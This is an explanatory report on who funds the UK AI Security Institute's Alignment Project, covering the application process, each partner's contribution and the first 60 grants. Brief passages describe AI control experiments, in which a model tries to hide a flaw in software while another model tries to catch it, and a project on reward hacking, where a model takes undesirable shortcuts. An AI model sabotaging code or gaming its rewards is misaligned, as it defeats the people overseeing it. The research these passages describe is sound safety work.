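# Who funds the Alignment Project, and what each partner contributes

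## What the Alignment Project is and how its funders take part

The Alignment Project is an international fund for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. Much of this research is about how people can oversee and control future systems that are more capable and autonomous than today's. The AI Security Institute, which leads the fund, wrote on the fund's website that it set up the fund because current methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow".

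The institute (UK AISI for short, since other countries have their own AI safety institutes) is a directorate of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. It describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its staff study what advanced AI systems can do, and develop and test ways of reducing the risks. According to its *Grants* page, it had already chosen 20 projects for its first funding scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, and opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The Alignment Project raised the maximum grant to £1 million and lists nine partners alongside UK AISI.

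The UK government, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, announced the fund on 30 July 2025, with backing of "over £15 million". The nine other partners at that point were:

- the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the Canadian institute's academic research programme
- UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder
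- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body for high-risk research
- the companies Amazon Web Services and Anthropic
- Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, all private funders

Transformer's article *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called the money a meaningful addition to the field and compared it with around $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of alignment work.

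The fund offered researchers grants, computing credits (prepaid use of a company's cloud computers) and venture capital (investment in companies that work on alignment). In its launch announcement, the UK government invited other governments, philanthropists and companies to join by contributing research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for startups. A partner could therefore join from the start without giving cash for grants, and its name on the list doesn't show how much money it gave, or whether it gave any.

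The Alignment Project covers AI control as well as alignment in the narrow sense. In *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post for researchers on the forum LessWrong, the AI Security Institute asked applicants how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, which is the alignment problem. It also asked how to stop AI systems from carrying out such actions even when they do attempt them, which researchers call AI control.

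### How an application reached the funders

Applications opened on the day of the launch and closed on 10 September 2025. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the AI Security Institute, describes a two-stage process in which all applicants used the same portal and forms, whichever partner might fund them.

An applicant first submitted an eligibility statement confirming that the host organisation was an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company. The applicant also agreed to give UK AISI and the other partners whatever they needed for due diligence (checks on matters such as legal registration and financial health). UK AISI and its partners both reserved the right to remove an application that failed these checks.

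Applicants next submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and the proposed work, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's research sponsors, the experts it later paired with shortlisted applicants, reviewed these against five criteria, and an application had to meet all five. The proposal had to be relevant to the fund's priorities, feasible, innovative and "actionable" (likely to yield outputs that somebody could use), and the team had to be able to deliver it with the resources requested. The published timetable allowed one week for this review, from 10 to 17 September, which looks very tight for the 800 or more applications that arrived.

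Each shortlisted applicant then had four weeks, until 15 October, to write a full application with the help of a research sponsor. Sponsors gave advice on scope, method, risks and budget, and made a final check before the applicant submitted. (In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, the figure is "typically" three weeks, but the calendar left room for four.)

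The sponsor's role ended at that point. A separate panel assessed the full applications because UK AISI wanted to avoid "advocacy bias", its term for how somebody who has spent a month improving a proposal will tend to want it to win. The panel made recommendations, and a Selection Board made the funding decisions, which UK AISI planned to send out between 5 and 19 November. Successful applicants would sign a funding agreement and start work within about two weeks, though UK AISI would accept later starts. Payments were monthly, in arrears, and depended on reports against milestones.

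### One list of applications, several payers

The funders are most directly involved in this process at the final assessment. In its guidance, the AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Its clarification document is slightly narrower, stating that only "certain funders" might add their own scoring methods. Under either wording, a proposal could do well with the panel and still not interest a particular partner. Neither document sets out the partners' criteria or how the Selection Board was to weigh a partner's score against the panel's.

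Companies faced extra terms, which also varied by funder. The AI Security Institute told applicants that only some of the partners would accept applications from for-profit firms, and that those firms might have to pass further checks. A firm that counted as an enterprise under UK subsidy law could be ineligible if it had received more than £315,000 of a certain type of public grant over three financial years. DSIT's own funding had even stricter terms. Under *The Alignment Project Grant Funding Agreement*, a model contract that DSIT published for applicants, the recipient accepts that the funded work is non-commercial research. A startup building a product would probably have needed a private investor. The institute pointed startups that way, saying that non-profits and universities would typically receive grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for a share of the business.

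The recommended length of a project also depended on who paid. It was 4 to 6 months for projects that UK AISI funded directly, and 6 to 24 months for projects under the Alignment Project in general. The ranges overlap only at six months, which suggests that the funders' money was not all held in a single account. The documents that every applicant had to work from were written largely around UK AISI's shorter grants. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the rules on equipment and software licences are based on a project of 4 to 6 months, and the payment schedule in DSIT's model contract has six monthly instalments.

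The clearest evidence is on the first page of that model contract, where DSIT warned that the contract covered only the projects DSIT itself funded, and that applicants funded by other partners "may receive separate agreements", possibly on different terms. Together with the separate scoring and separate project lengths, this implies that the partners drew on a shared list of applications but did not necessarily pool their money. UK AISI ran the call, sifted the responses and helped the best applicants improve their proposals. A partner could then choose from these proposals and fund its choice under its own contract.

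Canada's part in the fund closely fits this description, because researchers applied through a British call and a Canadian body paid them. Davidson (2025), in *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*, wrote for CIFAR that the Canadian AI Safety Institute was contributing up to $1 million "specifically" for Canadian research, and directed Canadian researchers to UK AISI's website to apply. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reported in February 2026 on four Canadian projects with funding of up to $165,000 a year. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta whose fellows include two of the four researchers, named CIFAR's programme as the source of their money and described UK AISI as the coalition's leader.

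Not every partner necessarily worked like this. DSIT wrote that partners "may" use separate agreements, so some of them may have given their money to DSIT to pass on. UK AISI also described the fund at times as if it were a single sum, telling applicants that the Alignment Project had "a total of £15 million funds available for distribution". When an applicant asked which organisation ultimately funds the project, UK AISI replied that a coalition of partners funds the grants and that UK AISI, with its own funding from DSIT, leads the coalition. It did not give any partner's share or say whether the money passed through one account or several.

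UK AISI also allowed applicants to bring in money from other sources if they declared it, and it described the funding agreement as a contract between the host organisation and "the funder(s)", so a single project could have more than one funder. The conditions on DSIT's money were again stricter than the general rule. Under the model contract, a recipient must notify DSIT of the amount, purpose and source of any matching money before accepting it. DSIT may refuse permission at its sole discretion, in which case the recipient must turn the other money down. Working out what each partner spent therefore requires knowing which projects each one chose and how they split the cost of shared projects.

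Who funds a project matters most to researchers when they want to publish. Two of the partners at the launch, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, sell AI products, and a researcher might reasonably wonder whether a company could hold back an awkward result. At the UK AI Security Institute's webinar for applicants in August 2025, someone asked whether publications needed approval, given that there seemed to be "multiple funders in the background". The institute replied that any restrictions would depend on the funding source and the type of project. It set no general rule guaranteeing freedom to publish or requiring approval. Standard reporting rules would usually apply to grants, while venture-backed projects might raise concerns about commercial or sensitive information. The institute advised researchers to settle the matter with the funder before releasing results.

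DSIT's own grants have fairly open terms. Recipients own the intellectual property they create, but DSIT gets a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use it. If DSIT regards the grant as a research grant, recipients may use it to pay for publishing their results. They must also publicly acknowledge DSIT's support. These terms do not bind the other partners. Researchers funded by another partner had to check that partner's agreement, which UK AISI's answers to applicants do not describe.

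### The first round

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* in February 2026. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight. Of those, 60 (59%) won funding, so the first sift was clearly the harder stage to pass. At most 7.5% of all applications succeeded.

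The winners came from fields ranging from economics to physics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the advisory board that guides the fund's direction and research focus. UK AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards.

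The 60 projects are spread over eight countries, according to the UK government's release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which also announced new partners and a total of over £27 million.

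## The public bodies at the launch in July 2025

Five of the ten bodies behind the fund at its launch spend public money: UK AISI, UKRI and ARIA in Britain, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR in Canada. The Canadian bodies announced a contribution of C$1 million. The British bodies explained why they were taking part, but the fund's launch documents don't show how much any of them contributed.

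### UK AISI

In the UK government's launch announcement, Peter Kyle, then the minister in charge of DSIT, argued that research to keep advanced AI "behaving in our interests" was crucial because the technology already outperformed people in some areas. He described alignment as a matter of national security and said it had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". He also expected more reliable AI to bring growth, better public services and skilled jobs.

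In the announcement, the government used trust to connect the security argument to the economic one. It argued that lack of trust holds back the use of AI, and that solving alignment would remove that barrier. This is the weakest step in the case. People could still distrust a perfectly aligned system because of its effect on their jobs or privacy, and many companies have adopted AI although alignment is unsolved.

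Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and said that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development. Highly capable systems that are misaligned could act in ways people cannot control, with consequences for the whole world. Irving called for more money, more computing power and more researchers from other disciplines, which he said would "increase the chance" of a good outcome. A government institute would want partners to help meet these needs. A DSIT grant can pay salaries, but a cloud company is better placed to supply computing power, and a venture investor can back a startup that DSIT's non-commercial terms would rule out.

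Neither man said how much of the £15 million came from UK AISI. The institute funds some projects directly, but the UK government's grant listing, *The Alignment Project*, gives only the total.

Ministers have since described the fund to Parliament in the same way. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called it "a funding consortium distributing up to £15m" in a written answer republished on the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A minister used almost the same words in a House of Lords debate the following month (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). By March 2026 Narayan had raised the figure to £27 million in another written answer, again without stating the government's share (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both written questions were about AI systems escaping human control, so he had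 no particular reason to break down the funding.

UK AISI also contributes staff time. The research sponsors who helped shortlisted applicants stay involved after the award. UK AISI told applicants to expect monthly calls with their sponsor, and its website, *The Alignment Project*, offers grant holders an expert researcher "to bounce ideas off". If all 60 projects have a monthly call, that is 60 calls a month for an organisation with a little over 100 technical staff, who also test AI models. UK AISI hasn't put a price on this work in its guidance to applicants, or said there whether the £15 million includes it.

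### Canada

Canada's part is much better documented. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which dates from November 2024, supports research through government-directed projects led by the National Research Council of Canada and through a CIFAR programme for research that academics propose. All dollar figures here are Canadian.

On the day of the launch, the Government of Canada (2025) announced that the Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR, would contribute $1 million to the Alignment Project. It put the fund's total at $29 million (£15.9 million). At that exchange rate, Canada's contribution was worth about £550,000, roughly 3.5% of the total. UK AISI lists the Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR as separate partners, but they made one contribution between them, so the list has at least one more name than there are contributions.

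Davidson made clear that the money from Canada was earmarked for Canadian research, although the Canadian government's wording suggests a transfer to a British fund. Because each funder could use its own scoring, CIFAR could wait for the shortlist and choose from the Canadian proposals on it.

CIFAR announced its choices in February 2026. Brooks listed four projects, two at the University of Toronto and two at the University of Alberta:

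- Zhijing Jin (Toronto) is using game theory to look for provable guarantees of good behaviour when several AI agents work together.
- Linglong Kong (Alberta) is developing a statistical test of whether corrective training can reliably remove bad behaviour that appears after a model's release.
- Yonatan Kahn (Toronto) is generating simulated particle-physics data, whose true structure is known in advance, to study how AI systems learn and how they change with scale.
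- Bei Jiang (Alberta) is adapting the statistics of rare events to measure failures that ordinary testing would almost never catch.

Jiang's project deals with dangerous failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to catch reliably. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test of ten thousand conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it. A developer could run that test on two models, find nothing wrong with either, and still not know which was safer. Kong's project deals with a related worry, that a developer who finds a fault may not be able to train it away. Amii gives the example of reward hacking, where a model learns to take undesirable shortcuts in its tasks. Kong wants to know when retraining is enough and when a model needs more fundamental safeguards.

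Each project receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. That is about £90,000 at the July 2025 exchange rate, near the bottom of the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million.

Canada has firmly committed $660,000 to named projects, about two-thirds of the $1 million it announced. This funds four projects for one year at $165,000 each. The remaining $340,000 would not cover a second year for all four at the same rate, which would bring the total to $1.32 million. Extending two would bring it to $990,000, so CIFAR may have planned to continue about half, though that is only a guess from the arithmetic. Part of the $1 million may instead be for the specialised computing resources and expert support that CIFAR also promised the researchers. CIFAR could also make the second-year grants smaller or find more money.

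The earmark also affects how much Canada added to the international fund. The money probably never left Canada, and researchers in other countries could not have won any of it. CIFAR's programme already had 12 other projects and might have spent the $1 million on Canadian AI safety research anyway. But when CIFAR pays for a Canadian proposal, the other partners don't have to, which leaves more of their money for other proposals. How much this helped depends on whether the four would have won funding without CIFAR, which the list of winners doesn't show.

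Canada also benefited from the arrangement, because CIFAR would otherwise have had to run a whole funding call itself to give out a fairly small sum.

Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, presented the partnership as part of a national economic plan. He called the present "a hinge moment in the story of AI" and said Canada was investing in scale, infrastructure and adoption while making sure responsibility kept pace with progress. In July he stressed the link between the Canadian and British institutes and the benefit to societies "here at home and around the world". When CIFAR announced the four awards in February, his emphasis was more domestic, which is closer to how the funding works. He said investing in these Canadian researchers would build "long-term economic resilience" and strengthen Canada's position as a leader in responsible AI.

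Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR, spoke mainly about research. She said CIFAR's job is to bring top researchers together on the most pressing problems, and that few are more urgent than making AI safe and predictable. She described the foundational research in CIFAR's programme as a way to protect the public interest while keeping the benefits of AI. Strome didn't mention the earmark in July, but Davidson made it clear in an article for CIFAR six days later.

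### UKRI and ARIA

UKRI's statement came from Charlotte Deane, executive chair of its council for engineering and physical sciences, EPSRC. Deane said the partnership would bridge the gap between fundamental science and the practical problems of alignment, and that by coordinating with UK AISI and others, EPSRC was "strengthening the coherence of our national AI ecosystem". That aim is reasonable, because three British public bodies were backing the same fund and could easily have duplicated one another's work. But coordination can mean anything from a large grant to a regular meeting, and Deane didn't specify what EPSRC would provide.

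UKRI had already worked with UK AISI in 2024, when EPSRC and Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, helped handle applicants' questions about UK AISI's first grants scheme (UKRI, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*, 2024). In the Alignment Project's first round, applicants used DSIT's portal and sent their questions to a DSIT address, so there is little sign from that round that UKRI joined to help run the project.

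Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said it was especially interested in partnering on "mathematically rigorous understanding and assurances for advanced AI systems". She said this would complement ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme. Researchers in that programme are developing mathematical languages to describe the world in which an AI system operates and to state exactly what counts as safe behaviour there. The system's controller would then come with a proof that it meets the safety requirements in that model of the world, and a computer could check the proof efficiently.

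The two programmes overlap in subject. A team led by Vanessa Kosoy, listed on ARIA's *Funded projects* page, worked on a mathematical theory of learning as a route to AI safety, and learning theory is among the fields of the Alignment Project's first 60 grants. Two of the Alignment Project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, also praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees. ARIA could plausibly have found proposals suited to its own programme in the shared list of applications. But Ammann spoke only of "opportunities to partner", which is not a commitment to fund them.

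ARIA's own programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, almost four times the Alignment Project's total at launch. Transformer compared the two sums in its report on the launch, but none of the £59 million should count towards the Alignment Project unless ARIA says so.

The launch announcement, the grant listing and UK AISI's lists of partners don't give an amount for UKRI or ARIA. The Government of Canada named ARIA among the members of the coalition behind the $29 million "investment", which weakly suggests that ARIA contributed something of value. That may not have been cash, because the same sentence names Amazon Web Services, which contributed computing credits. The sentence doesn't name UKRI, but the Canadian government didn't present the list as complete.

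The missing British figures may be in the bodies' annual accounts. DSIT (2026), UKRI's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-2026* (2026) and ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* all cover the financial year in which the fund launched and announced its first grants. Even if those accounts list the Alignment Project separately, they could understate a body's full commitment, because UK AISI announced the first winners less than six weeks before DSIT's financial year ended on 31 March and planned to pay them in arrears. Most of the spending on those projects would therefore fall in later years.

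## The companies, philanthropies and venture fund at the launch in July 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the only one of the five private partners at the launch with a published contribution figure, up to £5 million in computing credits. When the UK government announced the project, it gave no amount for Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures or the Safe AI Fund, and it quoted nobody from Halcyon or the Safe AI Fund.

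### Amazon Web Services

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, rents out computers over the internet. AWS credits aren't cash, so a university team can't use them to pay a salary or rent computers from another company.

University teams want credits because alignment experiments can need far more computing power than a department owns. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, tells its participants that many technical projects involve renting GPUs (the chips that run most AI models) or paying for expensive access to the leading models. In its guidance for applicants, the AI Security Institute offered credits for "training, experimentation, and scaling". A team might retrain an existing model to remove an unwanted behavior, test it on thousands of questions, and then repeat the work on larger models, since a method that works on a small model can fail on a big one. Silverstein and Ganguli,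 two of the first winners, plan to test their training method "at meaningful scale", according to the AI Security Institute, which would use up credits quickly. Bergemann and Morris, who are applying economic theory, may need very few credits.

If AWS's £5 million were spread evenly over the 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. At an assumed price of £40 an hour for a machine with eight high-end chips, that would pay for about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks of continuous use. A university group could run many useful experiments in that time, but it would be far too little to train a leading model from scratch.

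John Davies, an AWS managing director whose public-sector role covers the UK and Germany, said the free credits would let researchers "run control experiments and stress test the safety of AI models". In a typical AI control experiment, researchers have a model attempt something forbidden, such as hiding a flaw in software, while a second model tries to catch it. They repeat this many times to measure how often the safeguard fails. Davies also hoped the project would help companies, governments and academics develop generative AI "with trust at the forefront". AWS has a commercial interest in that trust, because customers who trust AI will rent more computers to run it.

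Credits are worth as much as cash to a team that would have rented AWS's machines anyway. The AI Security Institute let applicants include computing in their budgets, so credits could free part of a cash grant for salaries. Applicants could also ask for dedicated hardware for security or safety reasons, for example to isolate a model made to misbehave from other people's work. But £5 million is a ceiling, and AWS's actual cost depends on how much of it researchers use and what the machines cost to run. At the August webinar, the institute promised to explain later how it would allocate the credits. It didn't say in its February announcement how many of the 60 projects had received any.

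### Anthropic

Anthropic develops the Claude AI models. Its co-founder Jack Clark, then head of policy, said that as AI systems become more intelligent "it is urgent that we improve our understanding of how they work". He said he was "delighted" to work with UK AISI and the other partners, and expected the project to bring more attention to the problem. He didn't mention money or computing.

Several news reports went further. Transformer wrote that the project would offer computing resources "from AWS and Anthropic", and City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* and Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* said the same. The three reports are so similar that they may all come from the same briefing or an earlier draft of the press release, in which case they count as one piece of evidence. Two of them are also imprecise. City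 AM called Schmidt Sciences and UKRI "industry players", though one is a philanthropy and the other a public funder. Digital Watch said both companies would contribute cloud computing, but Anthropic's main business is selling access to its models.

UK AISI's own wording changed over time. The application guidance promised computing resources from AWS alone. At the webinar, less than two weeks after the launch, the AI Security Institute said it had a substantial computing budget "with AWS and other providers". By 2026 AISI was offering "cloud computing and API credits" on the fund's website, without naming who gave them. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a researcher's software sends requests to a company's model. API credits are a prepaid balance for those requests.)

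The webinar answer is the best evidence that Anthropic gave something of this kind, because in August 2025 Anthropic was the only partner besides AWS that sold computing or access to AI models. The later mention of API credits is weaker evidence, because OpenAI and Microsoft, which also sell access to models, had joined by then. UK AISI could also have bought computing from a company outside the coalition. Anthropic is a confirmed partner and seems likely to have given credits for its models, but no public information supports an estimate of their value.

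A researcher could use Claude credits to test whether Claude evades a safeguard, but ordinary API access doesn't let anyone examine the model's internal workings, which is often necessary to understand "how they work" in Clark's sense. City AM reported that a lack of access to models' weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and training data had limited even UK AISI's tests of systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A university team studying a model's internals would probably do better to use AWS credits to run a model whose weights are public.

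### Schmidt Sciences

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded the non-profit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. It funds research in AI, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and space.

On the day of the launch, Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced that it would join a coalition planning to direct "up to $20 million" to AI safety research. That figure is the whole coalition's £15 million converted into dollars, and the $1.3 million maximum grant in the same announcement is the fund's £1 million. The foundation didn't say how much of the total it would contribute.

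Mark Greaves, who runs the foundation's work on AI and advanced computing, called alignment "a great scientific challenge of our time" in the UK government's announcement and "the great scientific challenge" in the foundation's own. He said it would need the same creativity as past scientific revolutions, and that the project would speed up the work of leading alignment researchers and "attract brilliant minds from other fields". Economists and physicists later won grants in the first round.

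Schmidt Sciences announced its separate AI Safety Science programme in February 2025. By the end of July, the programme had awarded more than $10 million to 27 research projects, an average of about $370,000 each. Schmidt Sciences said that joining the Alignment Project built on this work. The earlier grants shouldn't count towards the Alignment Project's total, since the foundation awarded them before the project opened for applications. Because the foundation already had a way to choose and fund alignment research, it could have picked proposals from the shared list and funded them itself, much as CIFAR did in Canada, but this is a guess.

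Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic had also both backed the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, a programme of more than $10 million that dates from October 2023. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other philanthropic donors support it too. Schmidt Sciences has also funded two of the seven Alignment Project advisers whom the UK government listed at the launch. Zico Kolter holds a grant from its AI Safety Science programme, and the foundation has supported Yoshua Bengio's safety research. However, the separate Selection Board, not the advisers, decided the Alignment Project's awards.

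### Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund

The fund offered venture capital from "private funders". Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund are the most likely candidates, because both invest in AI safety startups.

Halcyon can also give money away. The Delphi Podcast, which interviewed its founder and chief executive, Mike McCormick, described the model as "nonprofit first, fund second". McCormick was a partner at GPV, a venture capital firm managing more than $1 billion, and has worked on grants, investments and new projects in AI security since 2022, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*. MATS runs a research fellowship in AI safety, where both men are mentors. McCormick wrote in his profile on Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures* that in two years Halcyon had helped founders start more than 20 organisations and companies, which then raised over $300 million from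 others.

Halcyon's interests cover AI safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Within AI safety, MATS lists several subjects that the Alignment Project also funds or could fund, including AI control and ways for people to oversee systems more capable than themselves. Matican, who works on Halcyon's investments and grants, concentrates on cyber defence, biosecurity, and the verification and control of advanced AI. Halcyon could therefore have contributed a research grant, an investment in a startup, or both. Neither man mentions the Alignment Project when describing his work for MATS fellows.

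The Safe AI Fund is an early-stage venture fund that Geoff Ralston founded after leaving Y Combinator, the startup programme where he was president from 2019 to 2022. McKay reported in *Former YC President, Geoff Ralston, Launches Fund for "Safe AI" Startups* that the fund makes first investments of $100,000 and offers mentoring from Ralston. The Effective Altruism website's listing for the *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund* adds that the investment is a SAFE "with a $10mm cap" and that Ralston introduces companies to larger investors.

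Under a SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, an investor gives a startup money now in return for shares later, usually when the startup next raises money at an agreed valuation. The $10 million cap is the highest valuation at which the $100,000 can turn into shares, so the Safe AI Fund gets at least about 1% of the company before later investors dilute its stake. At a valuation of $5 million, it would get about 2%. The $100,000 was worth about £75,000 at the time of the launch, close to the Alignment Project's smallest grants.

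Alignment is only a small part of what the Safe AI Fund looks for. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston gave six examples of companies he would like to back, and only one was about alignment or interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). The others included better information security, early warning of biological threats and tools for negotiating treaties. The investments he later named also fit this wider description, including Lucid Computing, which verifies where in the world an AI model is running, and the AI Underwriting Company, which develops insurance standards for AI agents.

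In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argued that safety must become a profitable business because philanthropy and regulation alone won't make it widespread. He compared it with cybersecurity, an industry he valued at $300 billion, which lets people trust the internet enough to do business there. But he accepted that some of the worst dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems, are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions" and need public investment and sustained alignment research. That is a good argument for a venture fund to join a coalition like the Alignment Project, although Ralston doesn't mention the project in either essay.

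### How the venture route was meant to work

Companies, including university spin-offs, identified themselves by selecting their legal type on the shared application form. At the webinar, the AI Security Institute said that investment in them would follow "a standard venture capital model", and promised to give details later on the timing of offers. The UK government's announcement makes clear that private funders would invest, although the institute's answers also describe "the fund" as the investor, which could suggest that the Alignment Project would own shares itself.

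A startup usually gets an investor's money up front, while the fund's grant holders had to wait for monthly payments. An investor also needs different information from a grant-maker, such as who owns the company, what it is worth and how it will make money. The expression of interest in the AI Security Institute's guidance had no fields for these, so any investor who liked a proposal would have had to ask about them separately.

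Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's chair, told City AM that alignment research is "a global public good", and public goods are hard to sell. A startup that publishes a better way to train safe models lets its competitors use it for free, but if it keeps the method secret, it may make money and do much less for safety. Products that help companies use AI safely, such as monitoring software, are easier to sell, and Schmidt Sciences described the venture part of the project as support for businesses adopting "AI safety tools and practices". It wrote that the project "will also seek" venture capital, which suggests that the money for investments wasn't fully in place at the launch.

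No investment has been publicly linked to the Alignment Project so far. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 winners in February 2026, it called them grant awardees and didn't mention any company receiving investment. Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* lists a $4.2 million round in January 2026 in which Halcyon and Ralston both backed a startup called Asymmetric, but it doesn't connect the deal with the project. An investor could have met a company through the project and kept the deal private, as often happens with very young startups. After the first round of grants, AISI still listed venture capital among the benefits for recipients on the project's website.

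## The new partners of February 2026, the £27 million total and what followed

David Lammy, the UK's deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced six new partners on 20 February 2026, as the AI Impact Summit in India was ending. The six were OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute put the additional funding at £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. OpenAI was the only new partner the UK government quoted in its press release, and the only one for which it gave an amount.

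### OpenAI and Renaissance Philanthropy

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it explained that companies that build the leading models are well placed to do research that depends on those models and on a lot of computing power, which outsiders struggle to get. But in many other kinds of research, it wrote, these companies "do not retain a comparative advantage". For example, a mathematician who wants to prove a theorem about overseeing AI systems doesn't need a data centre or an unreleased model. OpenAI wanted outsiders to pursue such conceptual and theoretical ideas, including some that might not fit any company's plans.

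OpenAI also wanted insurance against its own methods failing. Much of its alignment work goes into methods that should keep up as models become more capable, and it tests them partly by releasing models in stages. If today's dominant methods don't scale as expected, a lot of that work could fail at once. Research that starts from different assumptions is less likely to fail for the same reason. In the UK government's release, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, called for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

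OpenAI said its money would pay for more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 winners, the average award was £450,000, and OpenAI's grant would cover about 12 awards of that size.

Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that designs and runs research programmes for donors, is helping to administer the grant. Neither OpenAI nor the UK government mentioned Renaissance contributing money of its own. Its involvement suggests that OpenAI didn't simply transfer $7.5 million to the British government, though OpenAI hasn't described the route the money took.

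### The other four

The UK government was inconsistent about what Microsoft contributed. At the top of its release, it said OpenAI and Microsoft had both pledged "new funding", but when it broke down the £27 million, it mentioned only "additional support from Microsoft and others". Microsoft sells cloud computing and access to AI models, so it could have given cash, credits for those services, or both.

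Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, analyses and tests new models, supports regulators and works with other countries on AI safety. On its website, the institute describes its role in research as "conducting, supporting and participating", which could include grants, but it doesn't mention the Alignment Project. Australia and the UK have also signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, a joint statement on the memorandum by ministers Ayres and Charlton, lists shared expertise, joint research and support for an international network of similar institutes, but doesn't mention a contribution to the fund.

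The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools donations from several philanthropists and tries to make grants quickly, in AI governance as well as technical research. Its profile on the grant-making platform Manifund, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, lists more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed. JueYan Zhang has run the fund since it began in September 2023. His biography, *JueYan Zhang*, appears on Schmidt Sciences' staff pages for its AI and advanced computing team. Two of the Alignment Project's philanthropic partners therefore have a personal link, though this doesn't show that they share money.

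Sympatico Ventures is the least documented of the six. Its name suggests a venture capital firm, and the AI Security Institute lists venture capital among the project's sources of backing. Neither the institute nor the UK government described the firm when it joined or said whether it would invest in startups or fund grants.

### All sixteen partners and the sum

| Partner | Type | Kind of contribution | Published amount |
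|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | UK government | Grants through DSIT, staff time, running the fund | None |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canadian government | Earmarked money for Canadian researchers | C$1 million (about £0.55 million), jointly with CIFAR |
| CIFAR | Canadian research organisation | Chooses and pays the Canadian projects | Same C$1 million |
| UKRI | UK public funder | Not stated | None |
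| ARIA | UK public funder | Not stated | None |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Australian government | Not stated | None |
| OpenAI | AI company | Grant | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) |
| Microsoft | Technology company | "Funding" or "support" | None |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing company | Computing credits | Up to £5 million |
| Anthropic | AI company | Not stated; probably credits | None |
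| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | Not stated | None |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled charitable fund | Not stated | None |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropic non-profit | Helps administer OpenAI's grant | None |
| Halcyon Futures | Non-profit and investor | Not stated; possibly grants or venture capital | None |
| Safe AI Fund | Venture fund | Not stated; probably venture capital | None |
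| Sympatico Ventures | Probably a venture capital firm | Not stated | None |

OpenAI's grant is about 21% of the £27 million and a little under half of the £12 million that the institute added in February. No breakdown of the other £6.4 million has been published. Some of it could have come from launch partners, including UK AISI itself, if they increased their contributions at the same time. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is unlikely to have supplied most of it, because £6.4 million is about $8.6 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used, more than a quarter of the roughly $30 million the fund has raised for all its grants.

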